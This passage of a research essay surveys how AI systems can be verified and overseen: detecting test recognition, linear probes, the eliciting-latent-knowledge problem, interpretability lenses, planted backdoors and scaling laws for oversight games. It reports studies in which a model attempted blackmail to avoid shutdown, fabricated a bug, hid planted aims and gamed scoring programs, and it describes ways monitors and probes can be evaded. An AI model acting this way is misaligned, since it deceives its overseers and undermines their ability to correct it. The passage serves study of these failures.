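Reviewers also need to stay good at the task. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the people were better than the AI system, the teams tended to beat both. When the AI system was better, the teams tended to do worse than it did alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers need relevant skills, training, enough time and the power to intervene. Overseers without that power bear responsibility for harm they cannot prevent. The researchers also recommend several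 layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report while developers look for patterns across thousands. The hospital could check whether its software reviewers are keeping their skills by secretly adding known faults to some changes and counting how many the reviewers find.

Limits of memory and attention are partly fixed, since nobody can keep 10,000 lines of code in mind. Better tools can still make these limits matter less by changing what a person has to judge, as in the example of the line that limits the dose. It is less clear how far tools can remove confirmation bias. The bias persisted despite research and payment in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments tested only a few simple remedies on people with little training in the task.

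Some shared errors will survive any method that relies on human verdicts alone. Suppose two drugs interact in a way that no pharmacist knows about. The pharmacists would give the same verdicts whether or not the interaction existed, so no way of questioning them or combining their answers can reveal it. The hospital would need a different kind of evidence, such as blood tests from the first patients who receive both drugs.

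## Looking inside the model: what better access can reveal

The hospital can also gather evidence that does not depend on anyone's verdict about a particular piece of code. It can test the AI system many times and count the failures, or examine the numbers inside the model while it runs. If inspecting the model can reveal something that tests miss, that part of the gap is only missing information, and better access would close it.

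Suppose the hospital wants to know how often the AI system hides a fault in the code it submits. It sets the system 3,000 coding tasks and pays experts to examine every result at length, and they find no hidden faults. If the system hid a fault in a share p of its submissions, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent and lower when p is higher. The hospital can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

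A run of n tests without a failure puts the failure rate below about 3/n, so it would take three million such tests to show that the system fails less than once in a million submissions. That is a budget limit, but the calculation also makes two assumptions that more tests cannot fix. The tasks must be a random sample of the work the system will do, so the result does not cover an unfamiliar pump if all 3,000 tasks concerned familiar ones. The system must also behave the same way in the hospital's tests as in actual use.

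### Models that recognise tests

The second assumption is doubtful for current models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that the most capable models can often recognise an evaluation. Their benchmark measures how reliably models do so and how easy each test is to detect, and it includes tests of the kind that AI companies report when they release a model.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same ability inside six models. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word it reads. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, using weights fitted to labeled examples. At the best layer of each model, a probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than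 a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the model faces a test, although the model may not act on it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned. The evaluator could not trust the results because the model had so often said it was being tested.

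*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports an experiment showing that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model never attempted blackmail, and in 71 per cent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

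The model did not attempt blackmail in the first 180 runs, which by the usual calculation would have put the rate below 1.7 per cent. Researchers then removed the parts of the model's activations associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model now identified the test in only 3 per cent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7 per cent.

The experiment shows that a clean record can depend partly on the model's recognising the test. In most of the altered runs, though, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons. The 7 per cent does not estimate how the model would behave in an office, because the removal is itself an artificial change and six versions of one story are a narrow sample.

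### Evidence that something is absent

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalize from this kind of case in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objective, an aim it pursues but conceals. A model that hides such an aim in every test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so the verifier cannot tell from the record which model it has.

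As with the two versions of the pump's software, a verifier that sees only outputs faces a structural limit, provided that the model hides its aim in every test the verifier can devise. The hospital can make hiding harder by examining a random sample of real submissions afterwards, because the model then has no test to recognise. This would expose a system that often hides faults, but not one that waits for a single rare opportunity.

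Seth and Sankarapu accept tests as good evidence for many other claims. One success shows that a model has a capability, and repeated trials can show that it meets a stated standard of robustness. They compared the claims in 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that independent evaluators normally get. They discuss seven cases in detail, and in each one evaluators could not check everything the text calls for. However, Seth and Sankarapu read only four of the 21 in the original legal text, and it is partly a matter of judgment what access evaluators ought to have.

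Regulators of aircraft and medical devices also rely on statistical evidence. Seth and Sankarapu answer this objection by arguing that physics and chemistry limit how those products can fail, and that engineers know most of the ways. That holds for the motor in the hospital's pump, but much less for the AI system that writes the pump's software.

Another objection is that a hospital can limit the harm a system does whatever its aims are. The final line of code that blocks doses above the maximum does this, even if the AI system is trying to cause an overdose. Seth and Sankarapu regard such controls as a complement to knowledge about the model, because a law may require information about the model itself. For the hospital, the controls may matter more, at least for harms it can describe precisely enough to block.

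### When the system knows more about its own work

A reviewer who is more capable than the system can still miss an error if they lack information. Suppose an AI system copies a conversion factor from the wrong pump's manual. The number looks plausible, and a much better programmer who sees only the code can't tell where it came from.

Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent A that takes an action and an overseer B that rewards A according to B's estimate of the action's value. If A cannot predict how the estimate will differ from the true value, A does best by trying to do what B really wants. But A can often predict the difference because it knows how it produced the action. If A knows that a factor is wrong and that B will not notice, A gains nothing by looking up the right one.

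Christiano considered rewarding the agent for informative explanations as well as for good actions. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the two rewards conflict when a good explanation would lower the overseer's rating. Suppose faulty code earns 10 points if the fault stays hidden and 2 if the reviewer learns of it, and a full explanation earns 3 more. The system gets 5 points for a full explanation and 10 for silence. A larger bonus would make explaining the fault score higher than hiding it, but then the system might earn more from explaining bad code than from writing good code.

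### Two reporters that give the same answers

If the model contains the information, the verifier could try to extract it directly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows. Here a model "knows" a fact, roughly, if it represents the fact internally and uses it to make correct predictions.

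In one example, an AI system operates a building full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. A predictor takes the camera's current view and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People cannot follow the actions, so the system picks plans whose predicted video looks good to them. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake would look good too. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the swap.

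Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly:

- A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's own picture of the world and reports where it is.
- A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and reports that.

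| What happens | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| The system swaps it for a perfect fake | None | No | Yes |

Nobody can label the last case reliably, so the training data give no reason to prefer the translator. If people mislabel a few cases, the simulator fits the data better than the translator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

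One remedy is to let a trusted person operate the building and try to fool human observers. The operator knows what happened and can supply the right label. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to consider three others and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer gives a wrong answer, and training corrects it.

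Training could still produce a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks all 100 weaknesses. Its answers would match every label the operator can supply, but it would fail when the AI system exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows. The operator's labels extend the range of tampering that the reporter detects, but only up to the limits of human knowledge.

Another remedy is to penalise the reporter's complexity in training instead of adding more data. This might favour a translator, because a translator for one question needs only to locate a few concepts, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translator may grow as the predictor does, while the human simulator stays the same size. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, a rule that picks out "diamond" could be longer than a model of a human observer.

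Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a further proposal from competition entrants to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, as a translator's should. A human simulator can get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video, then describing that situation.

These counterexamples show only that a remedy may fail. Christiano and colleagues reject any method that could conceivably fail because they want one that still works for systems far more capable than people. They did not claim that the problem is unsolvable, and they hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. The limit is structural for a verifier who selects reporters only by how well they match human labels. Nobody has settled whether it is structural for a verifier who can also use the model's internals.

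### Explanations that no person reads

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to model internals. Its *Competing with sampling* starts from the problem of rare failures. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only if a model's output meets three conditions, each true one time in a million. Someone who can see from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent can multiply the three probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of an alarm. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, while estimating the chance of an alarm directly would take about 10¹⁸.

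The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single fault makes all three true once in a billion cases, the real probability is a billion times higher than the estimate. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* acknowledges this risk in proposing heuristic explanations, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. For instance, a tenth of the digits of π should be zeros if nothing about π favours one digit over another. A heuristic explanation can be wrong because, unlike a proof, it doesn't have to rule out every possible connection, but it may exist where we can't find a proof.

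ARC conjectures that every neural network has an explanation, at most about as large as the network, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can in the same time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle and expects the algorithm to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. People may find the explanation as incomprehensible as the network. They would then have to trust the algorithm that uses it, much as a reviewer can rely on Lean to check a proof without following it.

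The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) reports a first success with an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running it on any input. An MLP is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function. For an MLP with n units per layer, estimating the average output with an error of about ε takes time proportional to n²/ε² by sampling and n/ε² with the algorithm. In tests with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

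The advantage was larger for rare outputs. Using about as much computation as N samples require, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30 per cent. If the same were possible for the hospital's AI system, the computation needed for 3,000 tests could reveal a failure that happens once in 300,000 submissions.

So far the method works only for wide, untrained networks with random weights. Training creates the structure that matters, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which parts of it to track. The method also often took longer to run than sampling, since ARC had not optimised it for real hardware. The hospital would still need a detector that recognises a hidden fault when one occurs.

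A discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further problem of a model that behaves well throughout training because it plans to misbehave later. An explanation of its training behaviour might leave the plan out, since other plans would have led to the same behaviour. The search would have to find an explanation that includes the plan without also recording countless irrelevant details. A participant who had rejoined ARC replied that the organisation had much clearer answers in 2026 than a year earlier, but was unsure whether the critic would find them comforting. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation that year, calls the programme an ambitious bet.

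### Reading words from a model's activations

Interpretability researchers mostly have a more modest aim, a partial description that people can read. Gurnee and colleagues used a new tool for this, the Jacobian lens, to find the activations they removed in the blackmail experiment. The lens lists the words a model is disposed to say, now or later, given its internal state at one point in the text.

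Let h be the activations at one layer. The researchers measured how small changes in h affect the activations at the final layer, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers J. The model already has its own table, W, for turning final activations into a score for each word. Apart from some rescaling, the lens computes

WJh,

and the words with the highest scores are its reading of h. Averaging over many texts picks out what the activations generally dispose the model to say, as opposed to what they lead to in one sentence.

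The lens can show that a model has noticed something it does not mention. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a security bug, failed to find one, and inserted a fake bug to present as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" as the model changed its approach and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In other tests, the lens showed that a model had recognised a bug in code it was reading. A reviewer at the hospital could look for similar signs at the faulty rounding step.

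Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens detects hidden aims, using models in which other researchers had planted them. One model had learned to exploit the biases of the programs that score its answers, and to conceal this. The lens consistently found "reward" or "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the planted aim. An older tool, the logit lens, missed both words in the model with the aim.

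Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Across 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens often showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" for this model and almost never did for the comparison model. It found nothing on requests that did not involve code.

These results are encouraging, with few false alarms, but the researchers knew which aim they were looking for and which words might reveal it, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model knows neither. The lens also finds only concepts that have a one-word name, and it does not show how they fit together. "Overdose" might appear because the model intends one, or because it has just prevented one. Some readings make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues add that a model may carry out well-practised behaviour without using the activations the lens can read, so a hidden aim could be present even if the lens finds no sign of it. Hugging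 Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example of the method on an open model, which is a useful check on the tool but does not test whether it can find unknown aims.

### What a probe's error rate means

More exact error rates are available for linear probes. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes distinguished honest from strategically deceptive answers with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

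Whether that is good enough depends on how common deception is. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, the probe catches 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flags 999 honest ones, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged answers are deceptive. This still helps a reviewer greatly, by reducing the number of answers to examine from 100,000 to about 1,100. But the probe is not accurate enough to reject answers automatically if it matters that honest ones are kept.

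The error rates also come from answers that researchers were able to label as honest or deceptive. A probe that does well on these may have learned to detect something that accompanies deception in the examples, just as a reporter can learn what people believe instead of what is true. Companies could make this problem worse by training models until a probe no longer flags them, since the training might change the activations without removing the deception.

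Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose to combine three kinds of evidence for a claim such as "this model refuses to help make biological weapons":

- a probe that recognises such requests with an AUROC of at least 0.95;
- an experiment that disables the components supposedly responsible and checks that refusals fall;
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

Outside verifiers would repeat the analysis on sealed hardware, so the company would not have to hand over its model. Seth and Sankarapu consider the simpler parts feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models. They also concede that three kinds of evidence could share a flaw. If the trial fails, they would prefer that governments ask for weaker claims rather than accept weak evidence for strong ones.

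### Asking the model

A verifier can also ask a model about its own state. The limits on self-measurement rule out a complete report, but a report on one fact could still be accurate. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer, so Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked what it noticed. The model reported the inserted concept 54 per cent of the time. When they disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads that did most to pass such information along the text, the figure fell to 9 per cent. (Attention heads are the components that move information from one word to another.) Disabling the same number of other heads had no such effect, so the reports do depend on the internal state, though they miss nearly half of what the researchers inserted.

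A model's reply may also leave out things that its activations contain. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply for it, naming the option it had rejected. The lens showed a strong "BUT" at that point, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. An auditor who read only the reply would have misjudged the model's preference.

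Training can make a model's reports more honest. Gurnee and colleagues gave a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 27 records of work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, and asked it for progress reports. Another model graded each report from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the researchers trained the model to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted, even though nobody interrupted it during the test. The grader could check these reports against records of the fabrication, but no such record exists for an aim that nobody has discovered.

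Many models also write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. People or other models can monitor these steps for signs of a hidden plan. This method needs no access to activations, but it detects only what the model writes down. In 71 per cent of runs of the blackmail scenario, a monitor could have read that the model suspected a test. The evaluator that declined to assess a leading model based its decision on statements of this kind. If a later model recognised tests equally well but wrote about it less, the evaluator might go ahead with the assessment and get results that were no more reliable.

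OpenAI says that chains of thought became harder to monitor in its model GPT-6 Astra. Better monitors can't recover reasoning that the text no longer contains. This limit is structural for a verifier who reads only the text, but contingent for the developers, who could train models differently or also read the activations. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study in which a probe found that a model's internal signal for refusing a request dropped sharply partway through its reasoning, before the answer began. The drop was not visible in the output.

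### Opaque to whom?

All these tools produce output that a person or a program can use, but some philosophers doubt that people can ever fully understand AI systems. Writing about computer simulations in 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its elements that are relevant to knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the person, by nature, cannot know them all.

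Access alone does not make a neural network transparent in this sense. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) notes that anyone with a computer can run a network, but that this is very different from understanding its logic. Similarly, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that designers can observe every step of training and still not understand how the network learns. Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity", and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that a network may construct features with no clear meaning for experts in the field. If so, no list of English words will describe those features well, however good the lens.

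*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) interprets the "cannot" in Humphreys's definition of essential opacity as practical impossibility, which depends on a person's limited time, money and computing power. Essential opacity would then often be a limit on resources, though a human lifespan may make it impossible to extend those resources far enough. Under the definition, opacity also depends on who or what is trying to understand the network. A network that is opaque to a pharmacist may be less opaque to a pharmacist with a good interpretability tool, or to an algorithm of the kind ARC hopes to build.

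*Grounds for trust* (2019) replies that people can have good reason to trust an opaque process if it reliably gives the right results, as most people do with a pocket calculator. But an AI system that recognises tests may behave differently in the hospital than it did when its reliability was measured, so relying on its record requires independent evidence that its behaviour is similar in both settings.

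Which elements are relevant also depends on the claim. A reviewer can know that no dose exceeds the maximum without understanding the AI system that wrote the code, but may have to understand a great deal of the model to know that the system has no hidden aim. Essential opacity is therefore a much stronger objection to the second claim than to the first.

### Behaviours that someone plants

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant some behaviours in it that are provably undetectable by any tool with realistic computing power, so no such tool can find every dangerous behaviour in every model. Greater access to the model would not help detect these planted behaviours. They are therefore a structural limit for any verifier that must accept a finished model from a trainer it cannot trust.

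The theorem leaves open whether ordinary training would ever produce an undetectable behaviour by accident. Such training adjusts a model step by step to improve its score, and nobody is trying to hide anything from the verifier. In the statement of this limit, S includes every model that a malicious trainer could build, but the hospital may care only about models from a developer whose training it can inspect.

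The worry is more serious if AI systems help train their successors, because the trainer may then be the system the hospital distrusts. People could respond by keeping control of training and recording each step, which changes the verifier's position instead of improving its tools.

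## Measuring whether better tools narrow the gap

AI systems and the tools for checking them are both improving. The hospital could run two experiments to find out whether the tools are keeping up and what kind of limit remains.

The first experiment keeps the AI system fixed and improves the reviewers' tools. The hospital takes 200 changes from one system, secretly adds a known fault to half of them, and gives them to comparable groups of reviewers. One group has only the code, a second also has a program that runs test cases, and a third has an AI critic as well. These three groups spend two hours on each change. A fourth group has only the code but gets 50 hours per change, which separates the effect of time from the effect of tools. The hospital counts how many faulty changes each group accepts and how many sound ones it rejects.

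The second experiment keeps the tools fixed while reviewers check changes from increasingly capable models, each instructed to hide a fault in half of its changes. The hospital has to measure the share of faulty changes that reviewers accept, because accidents in ordinary use might fall as stronger models make fewer mistakes, even if reviewers get worse at finding the mistakes that remain.

| What changes | Missed faults | What this supports |
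|---|---|---|
| More time, same tools | Fall to the target | A budget limit |
| Better tools, same system | Fall to the target | A contingent limit |
| Better tools, same system | Level off above the target | These tools are not enough |
| Stronger system, same tools | Stay level | The tools work regardless of the system's skill, within the range tested |
| Stronger system, same tools | Rise | The tools must improve to keep up |

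No row of the table supports the conclusion that a limit is structural, because an experiment can try only a few tools. Suppose reviewers miss 40, 25, 18, 15 and 14 per cent of the faults with five successive tools. The miss rate seems to level off at about 13 per cent, but a sixth tool, such as a program that tries every permitted dosing case, might find every fault. If the remaining faults depend on pump software that the reviewers can't see, no sixth tool will help. The five measurements could be the same in both cases.

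Scientific peer review provides a partial example of the first experiment. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of the same papers from Nature journals, with 45 scientists assessing the reviews. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct, so AI reviewers found things that people had missed. But criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped by 20.9 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for two people, so a second AI reviewer adds less than the first. The comparison does not show how many flaws both AI and human reviewers missed, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws in these papers. The hospital can count how many of its planted faults both miss.

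### Elo scores for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the second experiment in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain an adversary called "Houdini". They varied the ability of both players and scored each model separately in each role.

The scores use the Elo system from chess. If a Guard has score G and a Houdini has score H, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

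1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

If the Guard is 400 points behind, its probability of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1 per cent. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. To lose no more than one game in 1,000, the Guard has to be about 1,200 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues compared these game scores with each model's general ability, for which they used its Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They proposed that a game score depends on general ability g in three stages:

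- Below some level g₁, a model cannot play the game properly, and its score stays at a low plateau.
- Between g₁ and g₂, its score rises by α points for each point of general ability.
- Above g₂, it plays as well as anyone can, and its score stays at a high plateau.

They tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models read the rules and wrote programs to play the game, and their scores showed all three stages.

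A player who brings the total to 16 will win, because the opponent can reach only 17 to 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning totals, so the first player can start with 1 and always win. Against an opponent who knows this strategy, the second player will lose, however intelligent they are. The strategy proves that this limit is structural. A plateau in the scores would not prove it, because it could also mean that none of the models had found a better way to play.

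### When the gap grows

The slope α, the number of game points gained per general point, can differ between Guards and Houdinis. Suppose it is 1 for Houdinis and 0.5 for Guards, and a model with a general score of 1,200 is equally good in both roles. If that model guards against a Houdini with a general score of 1,600, it is 400 game points behind and wins 9 per cent of the time. If both models then improve by 400 general points, the deficit grows to 600 game points and the Guard wins 3 per cent of the time.

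With the slopes reversed, the Guard starts only 200 points behind and wins 24 per cent of the time. After both models improve by 400 general points, their game scores are equal and the Guard wins half the time. The gap in oversight can therefore grow or shrink while the difference in general ability stays constant.

Plateaus can change the trend. If Houdinis reach their high plateau first, Guards can catch up, just as a competent player of noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent. If Guards reach theirs first, they fall further behind until Houdinis also level off. The line of code that blocks overdoses creates a plateau that favours the hospital, because a cleverer system cannot get a larger dose past it. Scores from the sloping part of a curve do not show where the plateau begins, so extrapolating to much stronger models is risky.

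### Four games between models

Engels and colleagues used four games to represent oversight:

| Game | The Guard's task | Steeper slope | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

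The version presented at NeurIPS 2025 has the same four figures. The 400-point gap is in general ability, so the Wargames result is close to 9.1 per cent only by coincidence.

At this gap, the judge in Debate hardly does better than chance. Debate still looks like the most successful game because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while a Guard who plays at random almost never wins the others. More encouragingly, on questions from TruthfulQA, a set that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained no advantage. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, neither side improved much.

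All four percentages are extrapolations. According to a post about the work, the models' general scores ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points. The researchers estimated success at 400 points by extending the fitted lines and assuming no plateau. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which 2026 models far surpass.

Backdoor Code is the game most like the hospital's problem. The Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output for an input the Houdini chooses. The Guard then reads the code and decides whether it is suspicious. Stronger Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those from weaker models. The steep slope therefore reflects programming skill more than deceptive skill, and stronger models will lose that advantage once every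 model can write a working backdoor. However, these backdoors were often obvious to people, and real attacks can spread across many files.

The other games also simplify oversight. In Wargames, a third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI system has escaped, so a Houdini can win with a plausible plan that it might be unable to carry out. The Houdinis in all four games were following a prompt, whereas training could make a model much better at deception. The Guards mostly relied on their own reading and reasoning, so the results measure how far general ability can make up for a lack of tools. They do not show how much a test program or a proof checker would help, so they cannot establish that the low success rates are structural.

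### Chains of verifiers

A weak verifier might do better with help from models of intermediate strength. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues calculated how well such chains would work if every step has to succeed and the steps are independent. Under those assumptions, the reliability of a chain of overseers depends on how quickly the risk of error accumulates across its steps.

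Suppose both slopes are 1, the final system is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. In a single step, the two advantages cancel and the Guard wins half the time. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard wins each step 76 per cent of the time, so the chain succeeds 58 per cent of the time. With four steps, the Guard wins each step 85 per cent of the time but the chain succeeds only 52 per cent of the time, so two steps are better than one or four.

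If the game favours neither side, a single 400-point step succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24 per cent of the time, so the chain succeeds only 5.8 per cent. Intermediate verifiers help only if each has enough of an advantage to make up for the extra chance of failure.

In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps and one step for larger ones. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of steps, so chains do not make oversight reliable in these games. In every game except Debate, success falls almost to zero at a gap of about 1,000 points.

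The researchers played each game as a single step and only calculated how these chains would perform. Relying on a real chain would also require evidence that a model that passes one check will be an honest overseer in the next. If related models share a blind spot, the steps are not independent, and that blind spot may cause the whole chain to fail.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

An earlier line of experiments asked how much a strong model can learn from a weak one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the method, known as weak-to-strong generalisation, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model, in the place of a human supervisor, labels a set of examples, and a larger model trains on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, another copy of the larger model trains on the correct labels. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

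PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent, and the copy trained on correct labels 90 per cent, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the copy, so PGR is 0.5. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5. EleutherAI, a research group, later tested several variants, and only one, which used the student's confidence, showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

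These experiments showed that a student can be more accurate than its supervisor. But the supervisor cannot tell when the student is right to disagree with its labels. In the example, the student is still wrong a quarter of the time, and calculating that error rate requires the correct labels. A hospital could use the method to train a better coding system, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether to accept each change.

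### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways to train a strong model from a weak model's labels. A supervisor with half a billion parameters trained a student with four billion to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

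The agents could not see the human preference labels that served as ground truth, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score each time. Some found out a label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. The scoring program was a weak verifier of capable systems, and none of the researchers had predicted how the agents would exploit it.

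A better test is whether the methods work on new problems. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but not programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training set-up, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. So for one pair of small models, the limit the human researchers hit was contingent, because a better method largely removed it. Whether this is also true for large models is still unknown.

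Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader task in August. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests, in small open models. Each kind was measured on three to five public benchmarks. The result on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that the new training closed, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. The geometric mean penalises neglect of one benchmark more than an ordinary average does. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

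According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the distance, depending on the behaviour. The best-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing mostly did well under Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, as Goodhart's law would predict.

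The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the distance, and the researchers' methods closed 20 per cent. But the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Where a trusted score already exists, much of the difficulty of finding a fix therefore seems to come from limited budgets, and cheap agents reduce that difficulty.

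In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of work, the early version scored 65 per cent under Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. This is only weak evidence about oversight across a large gap, since the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The Petri score was also not an independent test, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise it.

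A monitor checked 1,601 attempts from the main experiments and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The monitor and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed tricks that the agents also failed to recognise as cheating. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that their agents made little effort to escape detection, and that a system more intent on high scores might tamper with the evaluation.

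Both projects depended on scores that people had prepared in advance. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss research that has no such scores. They argue that even if AI agents are not trying to sabotage the work, their research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company could then become confident that its next model is safe when it is not. Better benchmark results do little to answer this objection, because benchmarks cover only the failures that someone has thought to measure. Spending more on reviewers may not help either, if they would overlook the same errors.

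### The gap inside companies

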